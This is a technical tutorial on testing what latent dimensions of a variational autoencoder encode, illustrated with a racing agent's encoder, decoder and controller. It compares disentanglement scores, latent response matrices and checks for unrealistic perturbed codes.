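A simple rule fits the whole column, with z_7 rising by 0.08 for each pixel that the far end of the road moves left. The first row alone would suggest that z_7 stands for the bend, but a bend is only one way to move the far end. To decide between the two explanations, the tester can combine the sharpest left bend with a car turned about 23 degrees to the left, which puts the far end straight ahead again. If z_7 returns to its value for a straight road, it follows the position of the far end and not the road's curvature.

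The tester should also compare each change in a dimension with that dimension's posterior spread. If z_7 has a posterior spread of 0.05, a change of 1.6 is 32 times the spread. In a dimension with a posterior spread of 0.9, a change of 0.1 would be indistinguishable from the variation in the random draw that normally produces the code.

A rendered scene may be unlike anything in the training data. For example, the racing encoder was trained on frames from a driver that acted at random and may rarely have approached a sharp bend in a good position. If the reconstruction error is unusually large, the encoder may be responding to how unfamiliar the scene is.

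### What recorded driving adds and hides

Testers can't change only the bend of a real street, so they often search recordings for pairs of frames that match in everything else. Suppose each property is spread evenly over its range, and two frames match on a property if they differ by less than a tenth of that range. About 19% of pairs then match on any one property. Ten thousand frames form about 50 million pairs. If the properties are independent, about 65,000 of those pairs match on four properties, and only about three match on ten.

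Recordings contain shadows, wet tarmac and other details that a simple renderer leaves out, and they show properties in the combinations and proportions that the car encounters. But those combinations can make a dimension seem to represent a property that has no effect on it. Suppose a track usually has wide strips of grass beside its sharp bends and gravel beside its gentle ones. Half the frames show a sharp bend. A lot of grass is visible in 80% of those frames and in 20% of the others. Let z_9 be 1 when a lot of grass is visible and 0 otherwise.

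The average of z_9 is 0.8 for sharp bends and 0.2 for gentle ones. Its correlation with sharpness is 0.6, and guessing "sharp bend" whenever z_9 is 1 gives the right answer 80% of the time. But among frames with the same amount of grass, z_9 doesn't differ between sharp and gentle bends.

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, describe this as the difference between observing a property and setting it. In their example, a 3D printer can make certain shapes only in certain colours, so a dimension that seems to respond to colour may be responding to shape. To estimate the effect of setting the bend from recorded frames, the tester averages over the grass in its overall proportions:

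average z_9 if we set the bend to b = Σ_g P(g) × (average z_9 when the bend is b and the grass is g)

In the example, this gives 0.5 for both kinds of bend, so the apparent effect disappears. The formula works only if the tester has measured the grass, every combination of bend and grass occurs in the data, and the bend doesn't cause the amount of grass. Rendered scenes meet the first two conditions, provided the tester knows what else the rendering changes.

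### What a probe can show

A probe measures how well a code predicts a property, usually from recorded data. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the latent dimensions. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can also use products and thresholds. A single-dimension regression measures how well one latent dimension predicts the property alone. In Mammen and colleagues' highway results, the whole code predicted clearly better than its best single dimension.

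Suppose z_3 is +1 for left bends and −1 for right bends, and z_7 is the sharpness of the bend, spread evenly from 0 to 0.02. The signed curvature is then z_3 × z_7. A nonlinear probe can recover it exactly, while the best linear probe has an R² of 0.75. A linear regression on z_7 alone has an R² of 0 because left and right bends cancel, even though no probe could recover the curvature exactly without z_7.

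In *Latent Verse*, Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026) used probes of increasing complexity to distinguish information that is easy to extract from information that is harder to extract. They tested codes for electrocardiograms and heart scans. Even simple probes predicted one heartbeat timing interval well from the electrocardiogram codes, but predictions from the scan codes were worse. For a rare lung condition, accuracy was high with every probe because most patients didn't have it. Similarly, if 5% of frames contained a sharp bend, a bend detector that always answered "no" would be right 95% of the time.

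If a probe predicts the bend accurately on new drives, the code contains information about the bend. This doesn't show that the car uses that information, because the tester trained the probe's weights separately from the controller's. The probe's score would be the same if the controller gave z_7 a weight of zero. A nonlinear probe might also calculate the curvature from several dimensions in a way that the linear controller cannot.

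Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, gave an image decoder the horizontal and vertical position of a bright spot and trained it to draw the spot. Linear probes could still find both coordinates in the decoder's later layers, and their accuracy fell only gradually from layer to layer. But the decoder failed to put the spot in the right place for pairs of coordinates missing from its training data. The later layers therefore contained the spot's position but didn't use it as two independent coordinates.

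### Four disentanglement scores

Researchers often summarize how a code relates to a list of properties with a single number. The four scores below are computed from the true values of the properties, v_1 to v_M, and the codes, z_1 to z_d. They don't require running the decoder, unlike a causal disentanglement score described later.

**The FactorVAE score.** Kim and Mnih proposed it in *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018). It looks for the dimension that stays still when a property stays still:

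1. Choose a property v_k, fix it at a random value, and let the other properties vary.
2. Encode a batch of images that meet this condition.
3. Find the dimension with the smallest ratio Var(z_j in the batch) / Var(z_j in the dataset).
4. Repeat for many batches, and assign each dimension to the property with which it is most often paired.
5. For new batches, use the stillest dimension to guess which property is fixed. The score is the share of correct guesses.

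The number and size of the batches vary between studies. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) uses 800 batches of 200 images for the votes and another 800 for the guesses. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* uses batches of 64 and first removes dimensions whose variance across the dataset is below 0.05. *Relevance Factor VAE* (2019) reverses the procedure by varying only one property and giving the vote to the dimension that changes most. This version is closer to the scene test, and it agreed better with the paper's own visual assessment of its models.

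A high FactorVAE score requires each property to have its own dimension that varies least when that property is held fixed and the others change. That dimension may still respond to other properties, and other dimensions may also encode the same property.

**The mutual information gap (MIG).** Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Entropy, H, is the total uncertainty about the property. For property v_i,

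MIG_i = (I(v_i; z_best) − I(v_i; z_second)) / H(v_i)

Here z_best and z_second are the two dimensions with the most information about the property. Suppose the curvature, sorted into bins, has an entropy of 1.8 nats. If z_7 has 1.2 nats of information about it and z_19 has 0.3, the score is (1.2 − 0.3)/1.8 = 0.5. The full score is the average of these scores over all properties.

MIG is higher when a code concentrates each property in one dimension. If z_19 were an exact copy of z_7, the gap would be zero. But Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring Disentanglement* that MIG doesn't measure whether the best dimension also carries other properties. The estimate also depends on how many bins the tester uses. A related score, SAP, replaces mutual information with the R² of single-dimension regressions, so it would miss the sharpness dimension in the earlier example.

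**DCI.** Eastwood and Williams's framework reports disentanglement, completeness and informativeness separately. The tester trains a model to predict each property from the whole code and records R_ij, the importance of dimension j for predicting property i. With a linear model, R_ij is the size of the weight. The disentanglement of dimension j is

D_j = 1 + Σ_i P_ij log_M P_ij, where P_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_kj

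It is 1 if the dimension matters for only one property and 0 if it matters equally for all M. The overall score gives more weight to dimensions that matter more for prediction. Completeness asks how few dimensions each property needs:

C_i = 1 + Σ_j Q_ij log_d Q_ij, where Q_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_ik

Informativeness measures the accuracy of the predictions and is essential for interpreting the other two scores. When Carbonneau and colleagues replaced the code with pure noise, a linear model that favours few nonzero weights still gave scores above 0.3 for disentanglement and completeness.

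**The interventional robustness score (IRS).** Suter and colleagues designed this score to find the worst case. Set property v_i to one value and average z_j over the other properties. Then set those properties to whatever values move z_j farthest from that average. Let A_ij be this largest movement, averaged over the values of v_i, and let B_j be the farthest that z_j ever gets from its overall average. Then

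IRS_ij = 1 − A_ij / B_j

The score for dimension j is its highest IRS_ij across all properties. A dimension scores high if its value stays the same when one property is held fixed, whatever else changes in the scene.

### How the scores disagree

Take a code that mixes two independent, normally distributed properties, both with a standard deviation of 1:

z_7 = 0.8 × curvature + 0.6 × offset

z_12 = 0.8 × offset − 0.6 × curvature

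This is a rotation by 37 degrees, close to the worst possible mixture of 45. The four scores rate it very differently.

| Score | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 1.00 | With curvature fixed, z_7 has a variance of 0.36 and z_12 has 0.64, so z_7 always gets the vote. Fixing the offset reverses this. |
| IRS | 0.57 | Changing the offset can move z_7 by 0.6/1.4 of its full distance if the properties have equal ranges. |
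| MIG | About 0.1 | The two dimensions provide 0.51 and 0.22 nats about curvature, which has an entropy of 3.0 nats in 20 equally full bins. |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.01 | The importance of z_7 is divided 57% to 43% between the two properties. |

Carbonneau and colleagues built codes that copied each property exactly into two dimensions. These codes scored 0 on MIG and SAP but 1 on the FactorVAE score. Their DCI completeness was 0.7 when the prediction model was a random forest and 1.0 when it was the linear model. Carbonneau and colleagues also used the scores to rank 36 trained models on two image datasets, and the rankings were often only weakly correlated or negatively correlated.

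Recent models show similar gaps. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, trained autoencoders whose decoders gradually turn noise into an image. On pictures of coloured shapes in a room, their starting model averaged 0.92 on FactorVAE and 0.83 on DCI over ten runs, but only 0.22 on MIG. Changing how the loss weighted different noise levels raised the three scores to 0.97, 0.93 and 0.40. The low MIG means that a second dimension often carried much of the same information about a property, or that even the best dimension carried little, so high FactorVAE and DCI scores are not enough to conclude that each property had a single dimension almost to itself.

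*Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues, 2026) compared models of recorded speech, where the properties were the sound and the speaker. The paper's own models scored higher than ordinary variational autoencoders on DCI disentanglement and IRS, but lower on modularity. Modularity, like DCI disentanglement, is meant to measure whether each dimension carries only one property, so two scores with the same purpose can rank models differently.

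An average over dimensions can also hide a bad dimension. In a model of simple white shapes, Suter and colleagues found a dimension that ranked in the top 18% on an importance score like DCI's, but in the bottom 4% on robustness. It followed the shape's size closely on average, but moving or rotating the shape could still change it considerably, and these effects added up. A controller that used this dimension to judge size would usually be right but occasionally make a large error. The table of responses from the scene test is therefore more useful than any overall score for judging a claim about one dimension.

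### When one property causes another

IRS assumes that no property on the list causes another. This is often false for driving, as with the car that runs wide in bends. Suppose its offset rises by 0.5 for each unit of curvature, and z_12 records the offset perfectly. If the tester changes only the curvature, raising it by 3 units, and lets the car drive through the bend, the offset and z_12 both rise by 1.5. A robustness test that treated this change in z_12 as an error would lower the encoder's score even though it recorded the offset correctly.

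The same test could favour a worse encoder, whose z_12 stores only the part of the offset that the bend doesn't explain. This z_12 would stay constant and seem perfectly robust, but it would not give the car's position on the road.

For this reason, Ong and colleagues left IRS out of their tests on two simulated physical systems. In one of them, the angle of a pendulum and the position of a light determine the shadow, so changing the angle must change any correct code for the shadow. But they used IRS on photorealistic pictures of objects in rooms, where size and background are correlated (large objects don't fit in some rooms) but neither causes the other. There, their model had an IRS of 0.80 and a MIG of 0.017. The code had twelve dimensions for six properties, so several dimensions could share a property and still be stable when the background changed.

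The tester can avoid the problem by placing the car by hand, keeping its offset fixed while the bend changes. If z_12 stands for the offset, it then stays constant. But the training data may have included few or no examples of a car in the middle of a sharp bend.

### Combinations missing from training

A dimension can track its property in every familiar scene but fail when a scene combines two familiar properties for the first time. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) investigated whether the encoder or the decoder causes this failure in *Lost in Latent Space*.

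*Lost in Latent Space* removed whole ranges of property combinations from three image datasets. In one, the models saw squares on the left and other shapes on both sides, but never a square on the right. To get codes that separate properties well, the paper trained the models to redraw one image with one property taken from another. The table gives reconstruction errors for one type of autoencoder, from the *Supplementary Material for Lost in Latent Space*.

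| Combination left out | DCI disentanglement | Error on training images | Error on the missing combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares on the right | 0.98 | 2.0 | 45.1 |
| Pill shapes in blue or purple | 0.97 | 7.5 | 224.2 |
| Cylinders in half of a robot arm's positions | 0.98 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Certain floor colours with certain wall colours | 0.95 | 5.9 | 32.9 |
| Two object shapes with a salmon background | 0.97 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

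In the first three cases, the models usually drew the right position or colour with the wrong shape, such as an ellipse instead of a square. The codes were also wrong, since the encoder placed the new images near combinations from its training data. The models did better in the last two cases, and in another version of the model the error for floor and wall colours rose only from 5.1 to 6.4. Montero and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the two properties affect the same pixels. Floor and wall colours affect separate regions, so a network can learn each independently, whereas shape and position together determine every pixel of the object.

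To test the encoder separately, they first trained a decoder on the complete set of white shapes and froze it. They then trained a new encoder to work with it, again without squares on the right. The decoder had learned to draw these squares, but the encoder still gave most of them the wrong codes. Encoders also failed when trained to output the true properties directly, without a decoder. Classifiers that read the codes can also fail on new combinations. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023), they did no better than guessing on two of three datasets, and the best results on the third were about 30% after correcting for chance.

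Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) found evidence in an earlier study, *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, that the decoder can fail on its own. They removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true value of every property, but it still couldn't draw squares on the right when training had left them out. When they left only one of 243 groups of similar combinations out of training, all their models succeeded, probably because the training images included close neighbours of the missing ones.

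Liang and colleagues trained a decoder on images that covered every horizontal and every vertical position of a spot, but left out the central combinations of the two. When given one of the missing combinations, the decoder drew several spots, each matching one of the two coordinates. The result was close to a sum of memorized images. The decoder did much better when they changed its design or its training data so that it had to draw each coordinate separately in the picture.

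Bends and offsets affect the same road pixels, so a driving model is at risk of both failures. If training never showed a car near the left edge in a sharp right bend, a tester can render this scene and compare the encoder's code for it with one assembled by hand, taking z_7 from a frame with the same bend and z_12 from a frame with the same offset. This works if the scene test has already shown that each dimension follows its own property in familiar scenes. If the encoder's z_7 or z_12 differs clearly from the assembled value, the encoder has failed on the new combination. If the assembled code decodes to the wrong road, or to two roads, the decoder has failed.

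### Combining the scene test and the code test

For a given dimension and property, the two tests have four possible outcomes. The tests can disagree even for a perfectly accurate pair of networks, as in the example at the start of this section, so a disagreement doesn't always mean that a network is faulty.

| Does z_7 move when the bend changes in the scene? | Does the bend in the reconstruction move when z_7 changes? | What this implies |
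|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The encoder and decoder both connect z_7 with the bend, at least in the scenes tested. Either dimension or property may have other partners, and the controller may ignore z_7. |
| Yes | No | The encoder records the bend in z_7, but the decoder doesn't draw it from there. Blur may hide the change, or the decoder may take the bend from another dimension. The controller could still steer by z_7. |
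| No | Yes | The decoder can draw a bend from z_7, but the encoder doesn't record these bends there. The scenes may be unfamiliar to the encoder, or z_7 may record a different property that the decoder combines with other dimensions to draw the bend. The slider says nothing about what the car detects. |
| No | No | There is no evidence that z_7 stands for the bend. The changes may have been too small, or the bend may be in other dimensions, which a probe on the whole code can check. |

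## Perturbed codes that no real image would produce

When a tester changes a code by hand, its 32 numbers may form a combination that no image would produce. The decoder still draws a picture, because its formula accepts any 32 numbers. That picture shows how the decoder extrapolates beyond the codes it received in training, which may have little to do with how it draws real roads. Changing the scene instead avoids this problem, because the encoder then computes every code from an image.

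A perturbed code can be unrealistic even when every number in it stays within its normal range. Suppose z_7 and z_12 are jointly normal across the dataset, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. A tester takes a frame in which both are 1 and changes z_7 to −1. Among frames with z_12 = 1, z_7 has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so the new value is 4.4 standard deviations below the mean. Fewer than one such frame in 100,000 would have a value that low. Choosing the step from the percentiles of z_7 would not have prevented this, because −1 is a common value in the dataset as a whole.

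### When swapping one number is safe

Taking the new value from another real image does not remove the problem either. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove how unusual a set of codes must be for such swaps to be safe. Let M be the set of real codes, and let I_j be the set of values that the j-th number takes in them. Swapping numbers between two members of M always gives another member if and only if

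M = I_1 × I_2 × … × I_d

In other words, every combination of individually possible values must be a real code. If M has this form, swapping values between real codes cannot produce a code outside it. Conversely, suppose swaps never leave M. Each value in any combination of possible values appears in some real code, so a series of swaps can assemble the whole combination, which must therefore be in M. If M also contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

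A disc of radius r fails this condition. Combining the first number of a code at its right edge, (r, 0), with the second number of a code at its top edge, (0, r), gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre. If real codes fill the disc evenly, about one random swap in ten produces a code outside it. If real codes lie only on the rim, almost every swap produces a code off the rim.

The penalty in a variational autoencoder reduces the problem by favouring independent dimensions, but it may leave large gaps between codes. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, trained a model on 3D-Shapes, a set of computer-drawn pictures of an object in a room. Two of the model's dimensions together store the floor's colour, and the pictures' codes form a separate cluster for each colour in that plane. Changing either dimension can move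 a code into the empty space between clusters.

### Clean pictures from unrealistic codes

A code that no real image would produce often still decodes to a plausible picture. In a model that compressed each image of a handwritten digit into two numbers, Leeb and colleagues found recognisable digits even at the edges of a square running from −4 to 4, far from nearly all the codes of real images.

A convincing picture can also come from parts of the decoder that real codes never activate. Grant and colleagues demonstrate this problem with a tiny network whose output is positive for class A and zero for class B. They added the average difference between the classes to a class-B input, and the output rose to 0.5, the highest value for any real class-A input. But this output came entirely from an internal unit that stays at zero for every real input. When they replaced the altered input with the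 nearest mixture of real class-A inputs, the output no longer indicated class A. Similarly, a perturbed code could make a decoder draw a clean bend without showing how the decoder draws bends from real codes.

Grant and colleagues also note that some departures are harmless, such as a change to an inactive dimension. Others appear harmless only in some contexts. In an extended version of their network, a separate context value determined whether the same altered input kept its class or switched to a third one, which is another reason to test many base images.

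### Decoding and re-encoding

Leeb and colleagues check a perturbation by passing the decoded picture back through the encoder. Let E(x) be the means that the encoder assigns to an image x. The latent response function is

h(z) = E(D(z))

The procedure has four steps:

1. Decode and re-encode the base code z to get h(z).
2. Replace z_j with another value and keep the other numbers, which gives z̃.
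3. Decode and re-encode z̃ to get h(z̃).
4. Compare h(z̃) with z̃ to see whether the perturbed code survived, and with h(z) to see which numbers the perturbation changed.

The method relies on a side effect of training. The decoder receives s + u, the encoder's mean plus the usual random noise, and has to draw the same image whatever the noise, so it learns to ignore small departures from s. Re-encoding its picture should then return s with most of the noise removed. To first order,

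h(s + u) ≈ s + J_E(D(s) − x) + J_E J_D u

where J_E and J_D are the encoder's and decoder's matrices of rates of change. The middle term is the effect of the reconstruction error on the code, and the last is the noise that the decoder failed to ignore. If both are small, the returned code is close to s.

For a linear decoder with orthogonal columns and an encoder with the correct means, the result is exact:

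h_j(z) = (1 − σ_j²)z_j

A dimension with a posterior spread of 0.05 returns 99.75% of its value, one with a spread of 0.95 returns about 10%, and an inactive dimension returns none.

### A heading stored on a circle

A car's heading returns to its starting value after a full turn. A single number would have to jump somewhere during the turn, so a smooth code needs two numbers. Suppose an encoder stores the heading θ as (sin θ, cos θ), a point on a circle of radius 1, and the decoder uses only the point's direction from the centre, not its distance, to draw the car's heading. A car pointing straight up the picture has the code (0, 1).

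A tester raises the first number of the code (0, 1) by 1, which gives (1, 1). No heading has this code, because it is 1.41 from the centre. The decoder draws a car turned 45 degrees to the right, and the encoder returns about (0.71, 0.71) for that picture. In the returned code the first number has risen by 0.71 and the second has fallen by 0.29, so neither number alone is the heading. A tester who looked only at the picture would conclude that the first number is.

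Smaller steps stay closer to the circle:

| First number raised by | Code that returns | Turn in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.707, 0.707) | 45° |
| 0.5 | (0.447, 0.894) | 26.6° |
| 0.1 | (0.0995, 0.995) | 5.7° |

The first number does not encode the heading by itself, although it again seems to with a step of 0.1, because the second number falls by only 0.005. In a different base image, where the car already points right, the code is (1, 0). Raising the first number by 0.1 gives (1.1, 0), but the encoder returns (1, 0), so the car has not turned.

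### The response matrix

To summarise these tests for a whole code, Leeb and colleagues calculate

M_jk² = ½ × average of [h_k(z̃) − h_k(z)]²

They draw z from the target distribution and replace its j-th number with an independent draw. The entry in row j and column k of the matrix measures how much the k-th number of the returned code changes when z_j is replaced.

The diagonal entry M_jj shows whether the encoder can detect the change to z_j. Two independent draws from the target have an average squared difference of 2, so the factor of ½ makes the entry 1 when the encoder fully recovers the new value. An entry near 0 means the encoder cannot detect the change, as with an inactive dimension. In the linear case above, M_jj = 1 − σ_j².

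An off-diagonal entry M_jk is large if replacing z_j also changes the returned z_k. When M_jk and M_kj are similar and clearly above zero, Leeb and colleagues suggest treating the two dimensions as one variable, as with the heading. If only M_jk is large, they interpret it as a causal link from j to k in how the model generates images. But the new z_j may be incompatible with the old z_k, in which case z_k changes because the returned code is moving back towards the codes that real images produce.

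A response matrix can be nearly diagonal even when each dimension mixes properties. For a linear decoder, the off-diagonal entry M_jk is the size of the covariance between z_j and z_k in the true posterior. After a 45-degree rotation, each slider in the earlier road code bends and shifts the road equally. The rotated code has posterior variances of 0.05 and a covariance of 0.04, so its response matrix still has 0.95 on the diagonal and 0.04 off it.

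### Adding the true properties

Detecting such a mixture requires labels. For each property c, Leeb and colleagues collect images that differ only in c and take the replacement values of z_j from those images' codes. The entry M*_cj of the conditioned response matrix measures how much z_j changes in the returned code after the replacement. If z_j is unrelated to c, all these images have nearly the same z_j, and the entry is close to zero.

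This works only if the base code comes from the same group of images. The published formula draws it from the target distribution instead. Following the formula literally would make even unrelated entries large, so the zeros in the published matrices suggest that the calculation used matched base codes.

The causal disentanglement score condenses the matrix into one number:

CDS = Σ_j max_c M*_cj / Σ_j Σ_c M*_cj

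With C properties, this value lies between 1/C and 1, and Leeb and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1. With matched base codes, all four entries for the rotated road code are 0.67, which gives a rescaled score of 0. The original road code scores 1. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes the score as an extension of DCI that takes the decoder into account.

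### Results on coloured shapes

The model that Leeb and colleagues examined most closely has 24 dimensions and a penalty weight of β = 4. Eleven of them are active, with diagonal entries from 0.75 to 1.05. For each property, the table lists the dimensions that respond to it, their conditioned entries, and the off-diagonal entries between the two main dimensions.

| Property | Dimensions that respond | Effect of each main dimension on the other |
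|---|---|---|
| Floor colour | 16 (1.04), 22 (1.06) | 0.18 and 0.16 |
| Wall colour | 15 (1.10), 23 (1.06) | 0.16 and 0.18 |
| Object colour | 2 (0.98), 9 (0.99) | 0.13 and 0.13 |
| Orientation | 13 (0.97), 14 (0.97) | 0.13 and 0.18 |
| Shape | 4 (1.13), 21 (0.84), 20 (0.21) | 0.52 and 0.06 |
| Size | 20 (0.99) | – |

Applying the formula to these entries, including the tiny ones left out of the table, gives a score of about 0.96. But five of the six properties are spread over at least two dimensions, and the dimension for size also affects shape. The score penalises a dimension that responds to several properties but not a property spread over several dimensions, so a high score is not evidence of a one-to-one match.

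Dimensions 4 and 20 show how the new method can differ from one that uses only the encoder. DCI gives dimension 4 an importance of 0.13 for predicting size, but the dimension's conditioned entry for size is only 0.02. Replacing z_20 changes the returned z_4 by 0.17, while replacing z_4 changes the returned z_20 by only 0.03. Leeb and colleagues conclude that dimension 20 controls size and that dimension 4 merely correlates with it.

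Leeb and colleagues also trained separate models with different penalty weights (β). As β rose from 1 to 8, the causal disentanglement score rose from 0.44 to 0.71 with 12 dimensions and from 0.52 to 0.78 with 24. The DCI scores were lower in every case, rising from 0.30 to 0.66 with 12 dimensions and from 0.49 to 0.73 with 24. They suggest that spurious correlations lower the DCI score. If they used the usual DCI formula, part of the gap could also come from how the two scores are calculated. A dimension whose importance is split 80% to 20% between two properties gets 0.28 from that formula but 0.60 from the rescaled causal score.

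The causal score is least informative when few dimensions are active. On simulated pictures of a robot arm, Leeb and colleagues report a perfect score of 1 for a 12-dimension model with β = 8. Their response matrix for a model with these settings shows only one active dimension, which responds to five of the seven properties, but the entries in its conditioned matrix give a score of about 0.5. Whichever score is correct, a tester should check how many dimensions are active before comparing scores.

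### When the encoder returns the wrong code

The method assumes that the encoder assigns the right code to any image the decoder produces. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, show that ordinary training does not guarantee this. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded an image of a coloured digit, it gradually drifted from the original. The standard loss constrains the encoder only on training images, so the codes it gives other images, including those from the decoder, can be wrong even when the loss is as low as possible.

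If re-encoding the picture does not recover the perturbed value of z_7, the perturbed code may be unrealistic, or the encoder may have misread a good picture. Unperturbed codes provide a baseline. If decoding and re-encoding a real frame's code typically changes z_7 by 0.3, a mismatch of 0.3 after a perturbation is not evidence of a problem. Measuring responses from h(z) instead of z also cancels constant errors, as subtracting D(μ) does for pictures.

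Cemgil and colleagues correct the inconsistency by adding a loss term that rewards the encoder for recovering the code that produced each decoded picture. Their method can also adjust an already trained model. But a tester who adjusts the racing agent's encoder is no longer examining the one its controller was trained with. It is safer to adjust a copy and use it only to examine the decoder.

Leeb and colleagues also acknowledge that their tools work best when the code already lines up with its axes, and that their experiments used mostly synthetic datasets. The response matrix discards the direction of each change and averages over base codes, so it would not show that the first number in the heading example turns the car from (0, 1) but not from (1, 0).

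### Practical checks

To change z_7, the tester can borrow values of z_7 from real frames whose other dimensions are close to those of the base image. Few frames will match on every dimension, just as few recorded scenes match on every property, so the tester should match on the few dimensions that best predict z_7.

The tester removes the inactive dimensions, scales the active ones to equal spreads, and measures the distance from the perturbed code to its nearest real neighbours. Measuring the same distance for real codes held back from the reference set shows what is normal. If the perturbed code is farther away than 95% of those codes, there is reason to suspect that no real image would produce it.

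Plain distance can miss a departure when real codes are sparse. Grant and colleagues list several alternatives. One is to find the directions that explain at least 95% of the variance among nearby real codes, then measure how far the new code lies outside them. In the heading example, the real codes near (0.71, 0.71) vary almost entirely along the circle. The step from (0.71, 0.71) to (1, 1) is at right angles to the circle, so its full length of 0.41 counts as a departure.

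The tester should also confirm that the chosen distance can detect unrealistic codes. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, tried to separate familiar from unfamiliar photographs using the average distance from each photograph's code, produced by a large image model, to 2,000 neighbours. A cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted every unfamiliar image on two collections of scenes. An average over so many neighbours may reveal little about the closest few, but the result shows that a distance needs testing. One test is to build false codes by taking each number from a different random frame, then check whether the distance separates them from real codes. If it doesn't, either the dimensions are nearly independent, which makes swaps safe, or the measure is too weak.

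Fumero and colleagues decoded and re-encoded each code repeatedly and measured how far its path lay from the end points that training images reached. This did better, reducing the share of wrongly accepted images to about 30%. Repetition is less suited to checking a slider, because it can erase the perturbation. Fumero and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each pass moves a code towards regions where real codes are denser. In the linear case, a dimension with a posterior spread of 0.3 keeps 91% of its value after one pass and 39% after ten.

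The tester can reduce δ until the change in the returned code matches the intended one. The test might require the returned z_j to change by at least 90% of δ, and every other number by less than 10% of δ. In the heading example, a step of 0.5 from (0, 1) fails because the second number changes by 21% of the step, but a step of 0.2 passes. For a weak dimension, the expected change in the returned z_j is (1 − σ_j²)δ instead of δ. If no step passes, the property may need two or more dimensions, or a curved path through the real codes.

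A code that is unchanged after being decoded and re-encoded may still be unrealistic. Leeb and colleagues trained a model on points from a double helix and found that codes on the boundaries between regions of real codes could also come back almost unchanged. The two cases can be distinguished by nudging the code slightly in several directions, then decoding and re-encoding the nudged copies. The copies move closer together near real codes and farther apart on a boundary.

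### A consistent round trip can still be wrong about the scene

Suppose every bend in the training images has a dark barrier along its outer edge. The encoder calculates z_7 from the barrier, not the road, while the decoder uses z_7 to draw both the barrier and the road. Raising z_7 then produces an image of a sharper bend with a longer barrier, and the encoder returns the raised value from that image. The perturbation passes every check above, and only changing the scene reveals the error, because z_7 does not change when the camera shows a bend without a barrier.

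Two networks can also convert an image and then recover it by using details that people cannot see. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn the maps back into photographs, rewarding the pair for recovering the original. Black dots on a white roof reappeared in the recovered photograph, even though that area looked solid grey on the map. The first network had encoded the information in faint, fine-grained variations in the map. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 drastically changed the recovered photograph, and compressing the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction.

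A standard variational autoencoder has no loss term that favors codes that survive decoding and re-encoding, so it is less likely to develop such a signal. Chu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which manipulating the output of variational autoencoders required visible changes to the input image. A tester can still easily check for such a signal by adding slight noise to each decoded picture, or compressing it, before re-encoding. If the change in z_7 disappears while the curvature rule still finds the bend, the encoder was probably not responding to the bend itself.

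## Does the controller or the predictor use the dimension?

The decoder and the controller both take the code as input, but each has its own weights. When z_7 rises by one unit, the decoder's weights determine how far the road bends in the picture, and the controller's weights determine how far the wheel turns. The racing agent's training does not tie these two responses together, so a dimension can pass every test of the encoder and decoder and still have no effect on how the car drives.

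### One weight in the racing controller

The controller in *World Models* computes a = W[z h] + b, and 96 of its 867 parameters connect the code to the three actions. Let w_j be the weight from z_j to steering, and v_m the weight from the memory value h_m to steering. The steering sum is then

u = w_1z_1 + … + w_32z_32 + v_1h_1 + … + v_256h_256 + b

If a tester raises z_j by δ, all the other terms stay the same, so u changes by exactly

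w_jδ

This holds for every frame and step size, so averaging over base images is unnecessary, unlike with the decoder.

The controller then applies the function tanh, which keeps steering between −1 and 1. Suppose w_7δ is 0.5. The steering moves from 0 to 0.46 if u was 0, but only from 0.96 to 0.99 if u was 2. A tester who records only the final action could conclude that z_7 matters on straights but not in sharp bends. It is better to record u as well, because the change in z_7 adds the same amount to u in both cases.

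A weight is hard to interpret without the dimension's spread over the dataset, because their product is the typical change in u. A weight of 2 on a dimension with a spread of 0.01 moves u by 0.02, while a weight of 0.3 on a dimension with a spread of 1 moves it by 0.3. If the agent drives on random draws rather than the encoder's means, an inactive dimension supplies noise with a standard deviation of about 1. With a weight of 0.3, that noise makes the wheel jitter in every frame, so the steering depends on the dimension but gets no information about the road from it.

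Each dimension also has a weight for acceleration and one for the brake. A controller could steer by other inputs and use z_7 only to slow down before a bend, which someone who checked only the steering would miss.

Weights can also be misleading when two dimensions encode the same property. Suppose z_19 always equals z_7, with w_7 = 2 and w_19 = −2. Changing either number alone by hand turns the wheel sharply. But a real bend changes both numbers equally, so their contributions to the steering cancel.

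### The route through memory

At each step, the agent encodes the frame, computes an action from the new code and the existing memory state, and only then updates the memory with that code and action. A change to z_j therefore affects the current action through w_j and can affect later actions through h. If the later frames stay the same, the change in the next steering sum is approximately

Σ_m v_m (∂h_m/∂z_j + Σ_k ∂h_m/∂a_k × ∂a_k/∂z_j) δ

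where h_m is now the updated memory value and a_k is one of the three actions. The first term in the brackets is the memory's response to the code. The second is its response to the action, which the change in z_j has just altered.

The controller can use z_7 indirectly even if w_7 is zero, so checking w_7 alone can wrongly suggest that it doesn't use the dimension. Suppose w_7 is zero and moving the z_7 slider bends the road cleanly. The controller ignores z_7 in the current frame, but the memory network also takes z_7 as an input. Its output h can therefore encode the coming bend, and the controller can use h to steer when the car gets there.

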